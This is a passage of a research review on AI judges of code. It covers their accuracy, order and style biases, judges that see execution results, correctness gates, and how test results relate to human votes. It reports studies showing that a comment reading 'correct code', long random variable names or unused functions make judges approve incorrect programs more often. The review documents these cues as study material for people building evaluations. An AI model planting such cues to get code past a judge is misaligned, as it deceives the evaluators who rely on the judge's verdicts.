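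Because of the same selection, 82% may understate accuracy on split pairs in general. A judge should have little trouble when a weak model fails an easy problem in an obvious way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost always right on the coding problems in JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark with answers from weaker models such as GPT-4o.

### Order and side-by-side viewing

The order of the answers changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Judging each pair in both orders balances out the order bias but doesn't make the judge better at finding bugs.

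Judges did worse when they scored answers separately. Jiang and colleagues had ten judges rate each code-writing answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the other answer in the pair, and between 37% and 60% of pairs tied. QwQ-32B scored the correct answer higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%. If each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both answers together.

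Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found the same difference when models had to pick the best of their own attempts. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairwise comparison improved pass@1 by up to 10% over scoring each attempt separately. Singh and colleagues argue that a model has no fixed scale when it scores one answer alone, so it often gives high marks to plausible but wrong code.

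Fetanat's approval rates therefore probably overstate how often the same judge would choose an invalid program over a valid one when shown both. The accuracies from CodeJudgeBench are a better guide for estimating how a gate changes a pairwise win rate.

### From accuracy to a win rate

Suppose a judge picks the passing program in a split pair with the same probability, a, whichever model wrote it. The part of the shift formula that covers split pairs then reduces to

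(1 − a)(pA − pB)

where pA and pB are the two models' pass rates. In other words, the gate moves the win rate by the judge's error rate times the gap in pass rates.

In the earlier worked example, A passes 58% of the tasks, B passes 72%, and 30 pairs in every 100 are split. With the measured accuracies on code-writing pairs, the override rule would have these effects:

| Judge | Accuracy | Split pairs overturned, per 100 pairs | Change in A's win rate |
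|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 5.4 | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 8.6 | −4.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 12.5 | −5.8 points |

Even a judge that is barely better than guessing produces a shift of less than six points here, because many of its mistakes cancel.

The invented judge in the worked example was right on 68% of split pairs, and A lost 8 points on those pairs under the override rule. If the judge's errors had fallen evenly on the two models, A would have lost 4.5 points. The other 3.5 points came from the judge's bias towards A's code. CodeJudgeBench can't be used to detect this kind of bias, because the two answers in each pair have the same author. An evaluator who knows only a judge's overall accuracy could therefore badly underestimate a gate's effect.

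### What a judge misses

In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) examined a judge's mistakes one by one. In each of the benchmark's 1,800 tasks, which cover six programming languages, a model fills in missing code. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), read each completion without running it and rated its relevance and helpfulness, with a maximum combined score of 10. Three experienced annotators scored 450 of the completions by hand.

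The judge mostly agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.81 between its scores and their average. It differed from them by more than 2 points on 50 completions, or 11%, and the researchers sorted these by cause:

| The judge's mistake | Cases | Its score was |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a subtle logic error | 19 | Too high |
| Rewarded extra code that the task didn't need | 12 | Too high |
| Marked down brief but accurate documentation | 13 | Too low |
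| Marked down unusual but correct code | 6 | Too low |

The logic errors included loops that stopped one step early or late, operators applied in the wrong order, and references to the wrong variable. A gate could catch these 19 cases only if the tests exercised the faulty code.

A gate would help much less with the judge's other mistakes. Code with unneeded helper functions can pass every test, so the judge would still rate it too generously. The override rule would keep terse or unusual code that passes from losing to a program that fails, but if both programs passed, the judge would still penalize the terse or unusual one.

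The researchers examined only large disagreements and had not asked the judge whether the code was correct, so the 19 cases out of 450 don't measure how often this judge misses bugs. A completion with a bug can still be relevant and fairly helpful.

Helpfulness and correctness also differed greatly at the level of whole models. GPT-5.5 passed the tests most often, at 43.5%, but the judge gave it only 6.11 out of 10 for helpfulness. Mistral Medium 3.5 got the highest score, 9.22, with a pass rate of 32.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick got 9.13 with 35.8%. If the judge's pairwise preferences followed these scores, a correctness gate could change the results a good deal.

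Mistral Medium 3.5's C# result looks faulty. The model passed none of the tests, and its answers had a textual similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions, yet the judge gave them 9.26. Zero similarity over 300 tasks suggests a problem in recording or processing the answers, so the C# figures are poor evidence about either the model or the judge. Without C#, Mistral's average pass rate is 38.5% and GPT-5.5's is 45.4%, so the disagreement with the judge remains.

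### Comments, names and length

If the appearance of code affects AI judges, their mistakes may favour whichever model writes in the style they rate higher. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* by changing how programs look without changing what they do.

The researchers collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem, and removed all comments from the solutions. They then changed the solutions in six ways, such as adding a comment that read "correct code" or replacing every variable name with 24 random letters. The judge saw one program at a time and decided whether it was correct. The table shows how often each judge approved incorrect Python programs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025.

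| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 19.3% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0% | 34.7% | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% | 18.7% | 39.8% | 16.5% |
| Comment implying a novice author | 29.0% | 13.2% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
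| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6% | 31.0% | 48.2% | 18.1% |
| One unused function | 32.8% | 19.8% | 43.2% | 17.2% |

A comment containing the words "correct code" made every judge more lenient. It also raised GPT-4o's approval of correct Python programs from 84.7% to 92.2%, so it made GPT-4o more likely to approve programs in general. Comments describing the wrong task had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's approval of correct programs to 60.5%.

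The effect of random names is odd, since people would find code with such names harder to read. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, single-letter names made the judge stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names increased this leniency.

Adding unused functions had a similar effect once there were enough of them. A single function shifted different judges in different directions. Adding eight lengthened the average incorrect program from about 365 characters to 1,975, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's approval of incorrect programs rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. The extra functions also made the code look more sophisticated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent sophistication.

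Moon and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases, without running them, before giving its verdict. This reduced some of the biases, but "correct code" still raised approval of incorrect programs by 6.7 points. The judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

### Labels on a pair

Verdicts on single programs don't show whether such cues matter when a judge can compare two. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, using the pairs from CodeJudgeBench. They left the code unchanged and added a short description of each answer to the judge's instructions. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on code-writing pairs. They are averaged over pairs with the correct answer first and pairs with it second.

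| Description of the first answer | Description of the second answer | Judge picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46% |
| Refined revision | Unrefined draft | 56% |
| Confident tone | Hesitant tone | 55% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | Plain presentation | 42% |
| Long and detailed | Concise | 39% |

Judges voted for an answer more often when it was labeled refined and less often when it was labeled long or richly formatted. This is consistent with the results on unused functions, because a judge may be impressed by long code and still react badly to a label calling it long. The result does show that evaluators shouldn't assume every judge rewards length and formatting. Neither experiment tested the layout of the code itself.

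Labels affected accuracy most when the judge could tell least from the code itself. On hard repair pairs with the correct answer first, labeling that answer "refined" raised accuracy from 43% to 62%. When the wrong answer came first and carried the same label, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

These numbers are less reliable than those from Jiang and colleagues because the general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, and the pairs it answered may not be typical. The formatting label also affected a stronger judge, which Zhao and colleagues identify only as GPT. With the correct answer first, the label cut that judge's accuracy on unit-test pairs from 77% to 63%.

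Ordinary comments seem to help judges slightly. When Jiang and colleagues stripped the comments from real answers, the judges' average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. When they kept the comments and all the surrounding explanation, it was 71.4%. Comments written to explain the code can help a judge follow it, but false or boastful comments can mislead the judge.

A gate would leave any such bias in place whenever both programs pass.

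### Judging the quality of working code

Other evidence suggests that judges can be too harsh. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models damage good programs in controlled ways. Some changes added bugs, such as swapping a plus for a minus. Others made working code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating sections or using single-letter names. The researchers ran tests to check whether each program still worked, and a programmer with 14 years of experience set its final score, from 0 for code that needs a complete rewrite to 5 for code that is ready to use.

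The average score was 2.94, excluding programs that scored 0. The judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both from 2025), gave average scores between 1.39 and 2.36, depending on the model and the scoring method.

Fetanat's judge erred in the other direction, but it gave a yes or no with a reference solution in view, while these judges estimated how much work a program needed. Harshness alone doesn't change the result of a pairwise comparison, because the better program still wins if the judge marks both down by the same amount.

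A more serious problem is that the judges were worse at assessing quality than correctness. Wang and colleagues measured each separately using the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With a simple prompt, the judges scored 0.35 to 0.40 at telling working programs from broken ones, but only 0.05 to 0.15 at telling ready-to-use programs from working ones that needed tidying. If the two groups were equal in size and the errors evenly spread, those scores would correspond to accuracies of about 70% and 55%.

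This is awkward for the override rule, which uses the judge only to choose between working programs. The judge did little better than guess at that, though it had some skill at assessing correctness. The experiment scored programs one at a time, and a judge might do better comparing two side by side. But if the weakness carries over, a gated win rate would combine reliable information about correctness with quality verdicts that are mostly noise or bias.

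### Newer judges and newer bugs

The identified judges in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, when judges were improving quickly. On the code-writing pairs in CodeJudgeBench, accuracy rose from 58% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A judge built on a 2026 model is likely to make fewer mistakes, so a gate would have less to correct. If the judge were right on 95% of split pairs and its errors fell evenly on both models, the override rule would move A's win rate in the worked example by only 0.7 points on those pairs.

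But the models that write the code have also improved. Judges were less accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which suggests that stronger models produce pairs that are harder to judge. Evaluators can check this by measuring the judge's error rate on the split pairs in their own evaluation.

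## Votes and judgments made with the execution result in view

The judges in those experiments had to work out what the code would do, whereas a judge with a soft gate can see what happened when it ran. The largest source of evidence on this kind of judging is BigCodeArena, the voting platform that Zhuo and colleagues opened in February 2025.

### Voting after trying both programs

As in Chatbot Arena, visitors to BigCodeArena vote between two anonymous answers, but the site also runs both programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It shows neither until both have finished, so that the faster model gains no advantage. Visitors can click through a web page, play a game, read error messages, or edit the code and run it again. The site names the models only after the vote.

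The platform collected 14,123 conversations across ten models in about five months. Zhuo and colleagues dropped conversations that had fewer than two turns or no code execution, and kept 4,731 votes.

Two experienced programmers then repeated 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original votes. They ran every program and had ten minutes for each pair. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The programmers differed from the original voters about as often as from each other, which suggests the votes weren't careless. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to the interactive nature of the task. Often both programs ran but handled inputs, error messages or the steps of an interaction differently.

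Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people used a program's interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. One visitor who had asked for an event planner picked a date, typed in a placeholder name and checked that the form worked. That did test the program, but with only one input. The visitor then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis. Similarly, someone who tried Program A, from the first example, with only the list 3, 9, 4 would see the right answer and have no reason to suspect a bug.

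The ratings count "both bad" as a tie, so a shared failure counts the same as a shared success. A reader needs the number of "both bad" votes to tell them apart. That number would still not show how often both programs fail, because a visitor can vote for the less broken of two broken programs, which counts as a full win.

### AI judges with and without the output

Zhuo and colleagues also used the votes to test AI judges, in a benchmark named BigCodeReward. Each of 15 judges chose the first answer, the second or a tie, with "both bad" again counted as a tie. The judges saw every pair once as code alone and once with the results of running the code, which could include printed output, error messages and screenshots. The table shows how often four of the judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, agreed with the human vote.

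| Task | Share of requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 36% | 59.1 → 62.4% | 57.7 → 65.0% | 61.6 → 65.8% | 60.0 → 42.9% |
| Problem solving | 23% | 52.0 → 57.9% | 43.8 → 57.5% | 52.2 → 63.1% | 50.7 → 54.5% |
| Games | 16% | 58.1 → 66.2% | 57.3 → 65.4% | 58.8 → 68.8% | 60.0 → 47.0% |
| Scientific computing | 14% | 52.7 → 59.9% | 53.3 → 63.0% | 57.4 → 63.7% | 54.8 → 46.6% |
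| Creative coding | 8% | 64.5 → 67.4% | 67.1 → 72.1% | 67.1 → 71.6% | 65.5 → 45.0% |
| Diagrams | 3% | 55.0 → 71.8% | 55.7 → 69.8% | 56.4 → 76.5% | 49.7 → 39.2% |
| All tasks | | 56.7 → 62.3% | 54.6 → 63.8% | 58.7 → 66.2% | 57.3 → 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with voters more often when given the execution results. The exceptions, InternVL3-78B and InternVL3-38B, improved on problem solving but got worse on every other kind of task, so they may have had trouble interpreting the screenshots.

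Excluding the two InternVL judges, the average gain was 6.8 points for problem solving, 5.4 for games and 3.4 for web design. Only diagrams gained much more, at 13.7 points. These figures don't support Zhuo and colleagues' description of the gains as smaller for problem solving. However, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B all agreed with voters least on problem-solving tasks, both with and without the results. A judge can see from a screenshot whether a diagram appeared, but can't tell from the printed answer alone whether an algorithm problem was solved correctly.

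Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the instructions. Judges that saw only code were told to focus "purely on code quality, structure, and theoretical correctness", a restriction missing from the other prompt. Voters had just used the programs and may have cared little about code structure, so this restriction alone could have lowered the judges' agreement with them.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.0% of the 3,785 votes in its test set went to the first answer, 43.4% to the second and 11.6% to a tie. A suitable baseline for these percentages is therefore 45%, the score of a judge that always chose the first answer. InternVL3-78B scored barely higher than that when it could see the execution results, while the two human experts reached 80% and 86%. The scores aren't comparable with those from CodeJudgeBench, where there were only two choices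 and tests had already established which was correct.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A judge that agrees with a voter may share the voter's mistake. Zhuo and colleagues give an example in which a voter compared two path-finding programs and preferred the second. Of the 15 judges, 14 gave a verdict after seeing the execution results, and all 14 preferred the first. The benchmark marks those verdicts wrong, but it has no tests to show which program finds the right path, so the voter may have been mistaken or may have cared about something else.

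In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), annotators reviewed AI-written code meant to reproduce published research on language models. They often labelled unfamiliar but plausible solutions "logically correct" although the output was wrong. When the AI judge erred, it tended to fail to recognise correct code that differed from the reference solution.

Newer judges still often disagree with human voters. *DSArena* (2026) compares votes on the work of data science agents with the verdicts of three recent models. On 500 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the voters 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. The judges gave more weight than the voters to statistical justification and less to visual clarity and presentation. The scores can't be compared directly with those in BigCodeReward because the tasks differ. But the disagreement looks more like a difference in priorities than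 a lack of ability, since three models from different developers scored within one point of each other.

The useful figure for a correctness gate would be how often a judge that has seen the execution results still picks a program that fails its tests over one that passes. BigCodeReward can't provide this figure because no one ran tests on the programs.

### Running is not passing

AutoCodeArena, the automatic benchmark introduced earlier as an example of a soft gate, replaces the voters with a judge. Each model answers 600 requests drawn from BigCodeArena, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares its answers with those of GPT-4.1. The judge's instructions distinguish three cases, which can be set against an override rule based on unit tests:

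| When the code ran | AutoCodeArena's judge | Override rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs succeeded | Compares the results, including any screenshots | If only one gives the right answers, it wins |
| One succeeded | Reads the code and must excuse a failure that the sandbox caused | The program that crashed fails, so it loses if the other passes |
| Neither succeeded | Reads both programs and can pick a winner | Both fail, so the result depends on the evaluator's policy |

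The judge must also ignore harmless warnings that appear where errors usually do, and it must not penalize a program for needing more libraries. A hard gate would fail a program that needed a library missing from the sandbox, unless the evaluator noticed and fixed the problem.

However, a judge that excuses a failure has to guess what the program would have done in a better sandbox by reading the code without running it, which is prone to all the errors described in the previous section. If it decides that a crash was the program's own fault, the judge has no instructions on how much that should count, so an attractive program with a real bug could still win.

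The first case departs most from the override rule. There, a program succeeds if it runs without an error, but most wrong answers don't cause errors. Program A runs without an error on a list of negative numbers and prints 0. It would count as a success alongside Program B, and the judge would have to notice that 0 is not in the list.

For programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Rust, the coding model has to put example test cases in its own code and print the results. The judge therefore sees results only for inputs that the model under evaluation chose. If the model tries its function only on positive numbers, the output may look flawless even if the function fails on negative ones. An evaluator who writes the tests separately avoids this problem.

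The standard also changes with the task. The judge must give most weight to correctness and efficiency for problem solving, and to the interface and user experience for web development. Ordinary unit tests would not capture the quality of an interface or the user's experience. Arena, which runs a similar platform called Code Arena, also argues for judging working applications, on the grounds that correctness is "only part of what defines real development". This is a good reason to show a judge the finished page, but a better-looking page need not win if one of its buttons does nothing.

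### Functionality first among many criteria

In *CriterAlign*, Li and colleagues have an AI model write 16 to 20 criteria for the task. The judge sees the results of running the code and decides which program is better on each criterion. The method splits tied criteria into finer ones. It then repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes. A final judge reads the remaining verdicts and picks a winner or declares a tie.

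The final judge must give the most weight to implementing the requested functions, followed by respecting explicit constraints and avoiding important errors. Efficiency, clarity, maintainability and design can also count, but they "should not outweigh major correctness or requirement-fulfillment differences". As worded, this is close to an override rule, but the judge has to decide whether a difference is major without any test results.

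The method also includes written guidance on what voters care about. Li and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the BigCodeReward votes and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarise where the judge's reasoning differed from the voters' likely reasons. The guidance puts visual correctness and interactivity ahead of code structure for web pages, and puts correctness and efficiency first for problem solving.

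On the 3,785 remaining votes, the full method raised the agreement of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 60.4% to 66.3%. Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Method | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 60.4% |
| Criteria, each program scored separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, programs compared directly | 61.8% |
| Tied criteria split into finer ones | 62.2% |
| General guidance added | 63.6% |
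| Order-dependent verdicts removed | 64.6% |
| Guidance for each type of task added | 66.3% |

Criteria alone added little, and they made results worse when the judge scored each program separately, in line with the earlier findings on side-by-side viewing. The guidance helped more. It raised the original judge's agreement to 64.4% without any criteria, accounting for about two thirds of the total gain. Other judges improved too, with Gemma-4-31B rising from 57.7% to 64.5% and Kimi-VL-A3B, the weakest, from 46.5% to 60.7%.

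None of these comparisons isolates the effect of putting functionality first. That instruction wasn't new, since the judge prompt in BigCodeReward already listed complete and accurate implementation as the most critical factor. The gains come largely from teaching the judge what voters like. If voters tend to overlook a certain kind of bug, a judge can score higher by overlooking it too.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how much a judge can miss this way. The task was to write a program that draws Rule 30, a pattern of cells built row by row. Whether a cell is on depends on the three nearest cells in the row above, so the rule is a table of eight entries. The original judge preferred the first program because it was simpler. *CriterAlign* chose the second, crediting it with better colours, clearer output and more consistent treatment of the grid's edges, among other things.

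The first program has a much worse fault, which neither verdict mentions. Three of the eight entries in its table are wrong, so it draws a different pattern, Rule 56. Starting from one live cell, Rule 30 produces a widening triangle, while the faulty program would print a single mark that moves one step to the right on each line, with no error message. *CriterAlign* picked the correct program, but one of its reasons was that the number of rows could be changed while the program runs, a feature that neither program has. A unit test of the second row would have caught the fault in the first program.

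### Judges that see test results

Evaluators can also show the judge unit test results, which are much stronger evidence than a clean run. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, tested this with Code Llama models' solutions to HumanEval problems. Claude Opus 5 read the task and two solutions, then wrote a small set of tests to tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 5 read the task, the tests and the result of each test on each solution, and could then choose the better solution or answer that it was uncertain.

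| The judge sees | Test writer learns this | Accuracy | 95% interval | Tests per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | In passing | 86% | 81–90% | 2.50 |
| Test results and code | In passing | 85% | 79–89% | 2.48 |
| Test results only | Four times | 88% | 82–91% | 3.06 |
| Test results and code | Four times | 87% | 82–91% | 2.63 |

Seeing the code made no measurable difference once the judge had the test results. However, each figure comes from only 100 pairs, shown in both orders, so the intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of a few points in either direction.

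This result has limited implications for a gate because every solution in these pairs failed at least one of the benchmark's tests. Hudson and colleagues left out pairs with one correct solution because the judge's choice would be trivial. An override rule that records a tie when both solutions fail would therefore have recorded all 100 pairs as ties. The soft gate still recovered a preference, which matched the reference verdict about 86% of the time.

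The reference verdicts also favoured test results. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, chose the better solution in each pair using criteria similar to the judge's. The researchers then dropped every pair where it was unsure or where its preferred solution didn't pass more hidden tests than the other. This removed the pairs on which reading the code might have led to a different answer from counting failed tests. Style played no part in the verdict either, so the experiment doesn't suggest that a judge can assess readability without seeing the code.

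The choice of tests also affected the result. When simply asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 per pair. Pressing it hard for a short, relevant set brought that below two but made the judge less accurate. The best prompts described a game in which the test writer gains by using few tests but loses if a second writer can change the judge's verdict by adding more.

Other designs have the judge gather its own evidence. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a tool runs both answers, can write extra unit tests, and passes its findings to a model that makes the final choice. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the judge to write and run Python code while it compares the answers. Both are soft gates, since the judge takes a failed test into account but can still choose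 the answer that failed. Their verdicts also depend on how well the judge tests the code.

### Following or overruling the tests

If a judge always followed the tests in split pairs and its other verdicts stayed the same, a soft gate would give the same result as an override rule that lets the judge decide when both programs fail. In the first worked example, that rule gave model A a 50% win rate. If the judge still chose the failing program in a tenth of the split pairs, A's win rate would be 51.4%.

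That difference could be an error or an improvement, depending on why the judge overruled the tests. Hudson and colleagues instructed their judge to check every test against the task, give wrong tests no weight, and count a failure that showed a misreading of the task more heavily than several failures on rare inputs. In the earlier example, a careless test with an empty list made the override rule pick the wrong program. A judge following these instructions could see that the task ruled out empty lists, ignore the test, and look for a better reason to choose.

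The same freedom lets a judge dismiss a valid test failure because the rest of the program looks good. An evaluator can track this by recording every split pair in which the judge chose the failing program, along with the test the judge rejected and the reason it gave. A person can then check whether the test or the judge was wrong, which is much less work than reviewing every comparison.

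## How well test results predict human preference

If people applied a correctness gate when judging code, a program that fails its tests would almost never win a vote against one that passes. Few datasets record both the vote and the test results for the same pair of programs, so researchers have mostly compared whole models, asking whether those that pass more tests also win more votes.

### Tests, instructions and ratings

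*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that voters also care whether code follows instructions about how to write it. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A recursive function can pass every test and still not be what the user asked for.

To measure this, they wrote 30 instructions that software can check. Most checks rely on Ruff, a tool with more than 800 rules for Python code. One instruction limits lines to 79 characters, and another limits the number of branches in a function. Others cover documentation, error handling and the choice of library functions.

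They tested 31 models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of problems with unit tests: 1,140 real-world programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model got two scores. Func is its pass@1 on the original problems. IF, for instruction following, is the share of problems on which it obeyed one added instruction. The composite score is

α·IF + (1 − α)·Func

where α is the weight on instruction following, from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues compared this score with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which draw on more than 800,000 votes. The ratings adjust for the length and formatting of answers, but the conclusions were the same without that adjustment.

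On real-world tasks, the best value of α was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It was 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. The scores that Zhong and colleagues publish for each model give these Pearson correlations with the ratings:

| Score | Real-world tasks, 30 models | Contest problems, 23 models |
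|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Instruction following alone | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mix with α = 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

One of the 31 models had no rating, and the contest results exclude seven models that often failed to return a complete answer. The gap on real-world tasks is wider by Spearman correlation, which is 0.59 for tests, 0.70 for instruction following and 0.73 for the best mix.

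On contest problems, the mix's Pearson correlation is only about 0.01 higher than that of tests alone, although Zhong and colleagues describe the mix as better than either score "by a clear margin" in every case.

On the real-world tasks, instruction following influences the composite more than tests do, despite its weight of 0.4, because the models' IF scores vary about twice as much as their test scores. The weight therefore doesn't mean that voters care less about instructions than about tests.

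Much of the correlation between test results and ratings on those tasks comes from two weak models. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B passed 38% and 40% of the tasks, while the other 28 models passed between 44% and 53%. Without those two, the correlation between test results and ratings falls from 0.66 to 0.46, while the correlation between instruction following and ratings falls only from 0.70 to 0.63. Voters also disliked the two models that did worst on the tests, but test results are poor predictors of how voters rank the rest. GPT-5 passed 46.5% of the tasks and Qwen 2.5 Coder, an older open model, passed 49.4%, yet GPT-5's rating was 142 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons between the two.

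Zhong and colleagues also conclude that people value correctness most in contest programming and instruction following most in everyday work. Their data can't establish this, because they compared both benchmarks with the same overall coding ratings. The contest problems may predict votes better because the models' pass rates on them vary more, from 22% to 85%.

The voters on LMArena also did not ask for these particular instructions. A model with a high IF score may win votes because it follows requests carefully, not because voters prefer 79-character lines.

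### What model averages hide

A correlation between averages can't show whether voters reject a particular answer because it fails. In SWE-IF, the two scores also come from different programs, with Func measured on answers to the original problems and IF on answers to prompts with an added instruction. The difference matters because instructions can lead a model to break its code. Adding five instructions to a prompt reduced the average pass rate by about 6% of its original value on each benchmark.

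Suppose two models, D and E, each attempt 100 tasks that come with one instruction:

| Result | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests and follows the instruction | 40 | 50 |
| Only passes the tests | 10 | 10 |
| Only follows the instruction | 45 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 30 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 60% |
| Instruction following | 85% | 60% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.4 | 64 | 60 |
| Credit for instructions only if the code passes | 40 | 50 |

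D leads by 4 points under the weighted sum, but E leads by 10 under the gate, because 45 of the programs in which D followed the instruction don't work. The averages alone don't determine the gated score, since with the same pass rate and instruction score, D could have written a working program that followed the instruction on as few as 35 tasks or as many as 50.

The ranking from the weighted sum doesn't show that voters let style make up for failed tests, either. Suppose voters always choose passing code over failing code, and consider the instruction only when both programs pass or both fail. If the models' results on each task are unrelated, D wins 51% of comparisons, so these voters rank the models in the same order as the weighted sum. If they instead declared a tie whenever both programs failed, D would win only 44.5%.

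Researchers could tell these kinds of voters apart by running tests on the answers that people actually voted on.

### Votes cast in a code editor

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost no relationship between programmers' votes and test-based benchmarks. They built an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that suggested two completions from different models as a programmer typed. It waited until both were ready, then showed them one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab inserted the first and Shift+Tab the second, and either counted as a vote. A programmer who liked neither could keep typing.

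In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking had Spearman correlations of between −0.15 and 0.10 with the rankings from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking.

Ten models are too few to measure these correlations well. A correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7, and even 0.62 is not clearly different from zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that tests and votes are unrelated.

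The models' ratings were also close together, implying that DeepSeek Coder, the top model, would beat GPT-4o mini, the bottom one, only 55% of the time. One reason is that voters chose the first completion 86% of the time. Because the order was random, this habit didn't favour any model, but it pushed every win rate towards 50%. If the habit were equally strong for every pair of models, no model could win more than 64% of its comparisons with another.

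Programmers took a median of 6 seconds to choose the first completion and 9 seconds to choose the second. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the programmers weren't pressing Tab automatically. But a few seconds is little time to look for a subtle bug, and they voted before running the code. Longer completions also won more votes. Adjusting for length and speed changed some middle rankings but kept the broad tiers the same.

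### Explanations other than taste

Benchmark results may differ from voters' preferences because the two cover different tasks. Only 18% of the code in Copilot Arena involved designing algorithms, which is the main task in many benchmarks. When Chi and colleagues compared those tasks with work on websites and servers, the win rate changed by more than 16 percentage points for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. When they compared Python with other languages, it changed that much for only three pairs. A model can therefore do well on algorithm problems and lose votes on other tasks even if no voter prefers broken code.

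Much of the work was also unfinished. One web page in the data contained a random-number function with the last part of its formula missing. An evaluator would have no tests for a file in that state. The best completion fits what the programmer plans to write next, even if it needs a small correction.

Habit also matters. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates were more likely to accept new suggestions. This is a serious problem when comparing acceptance rates between products with different users. It matters less in Copilot Arena, where the same person sees both completions, though it may affect who votes most.

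Disagreements remain when people can see more of the results. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied users of OpenHands, a coding agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. Each time the agent stopped, the site invited the user to rate it from one to five stars, and users rated about 5% of sessions. They then matched seven kinds of task to benchmarks and compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.

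GPT-5 outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude higher on four of the seven kinds of task. The results conflicted most for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19.0% higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users. GPT-5 was well ahead on both measures for repairing automated build and test systems.

The paper reports a weak negative correlation between the two sets of differences, but the seven pairs of figures it prints give a positive one of about 0.3. With seven points, either correlation could be due to chance. The conflicts on particular tasks are more informative, although some are based on only a few dozen ratings.

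These users did care about failures. In 20 sessions with low ratings, the researchers found repeated problems such as failed tests and missing dependencies, and users grew frustrated after several attempts to fix them. But a rating covers the whole experience of working with an agent, including how well it understood the request, while a benchmark scores only the final code.

Better test scores may also bring less practical benefit than expected. *The RealHumanEval* (2024), a study of 243 people who programmed with AI help, found that gaps between models' benchmark scores were not proportional to gaps in how productive people were with each model.

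### Developers looking for known flaws

Studies of individual answers show a closer link between tests and human judgment. In the 2022 study of professional programmers described earlier, Dibia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between passing the tests and the programmers' ratings of usefulness. Usefulness correlated less with either of two measures of similarity to a reference solution. However, the programmers could see the tests and a correct solution, which helped them judge.

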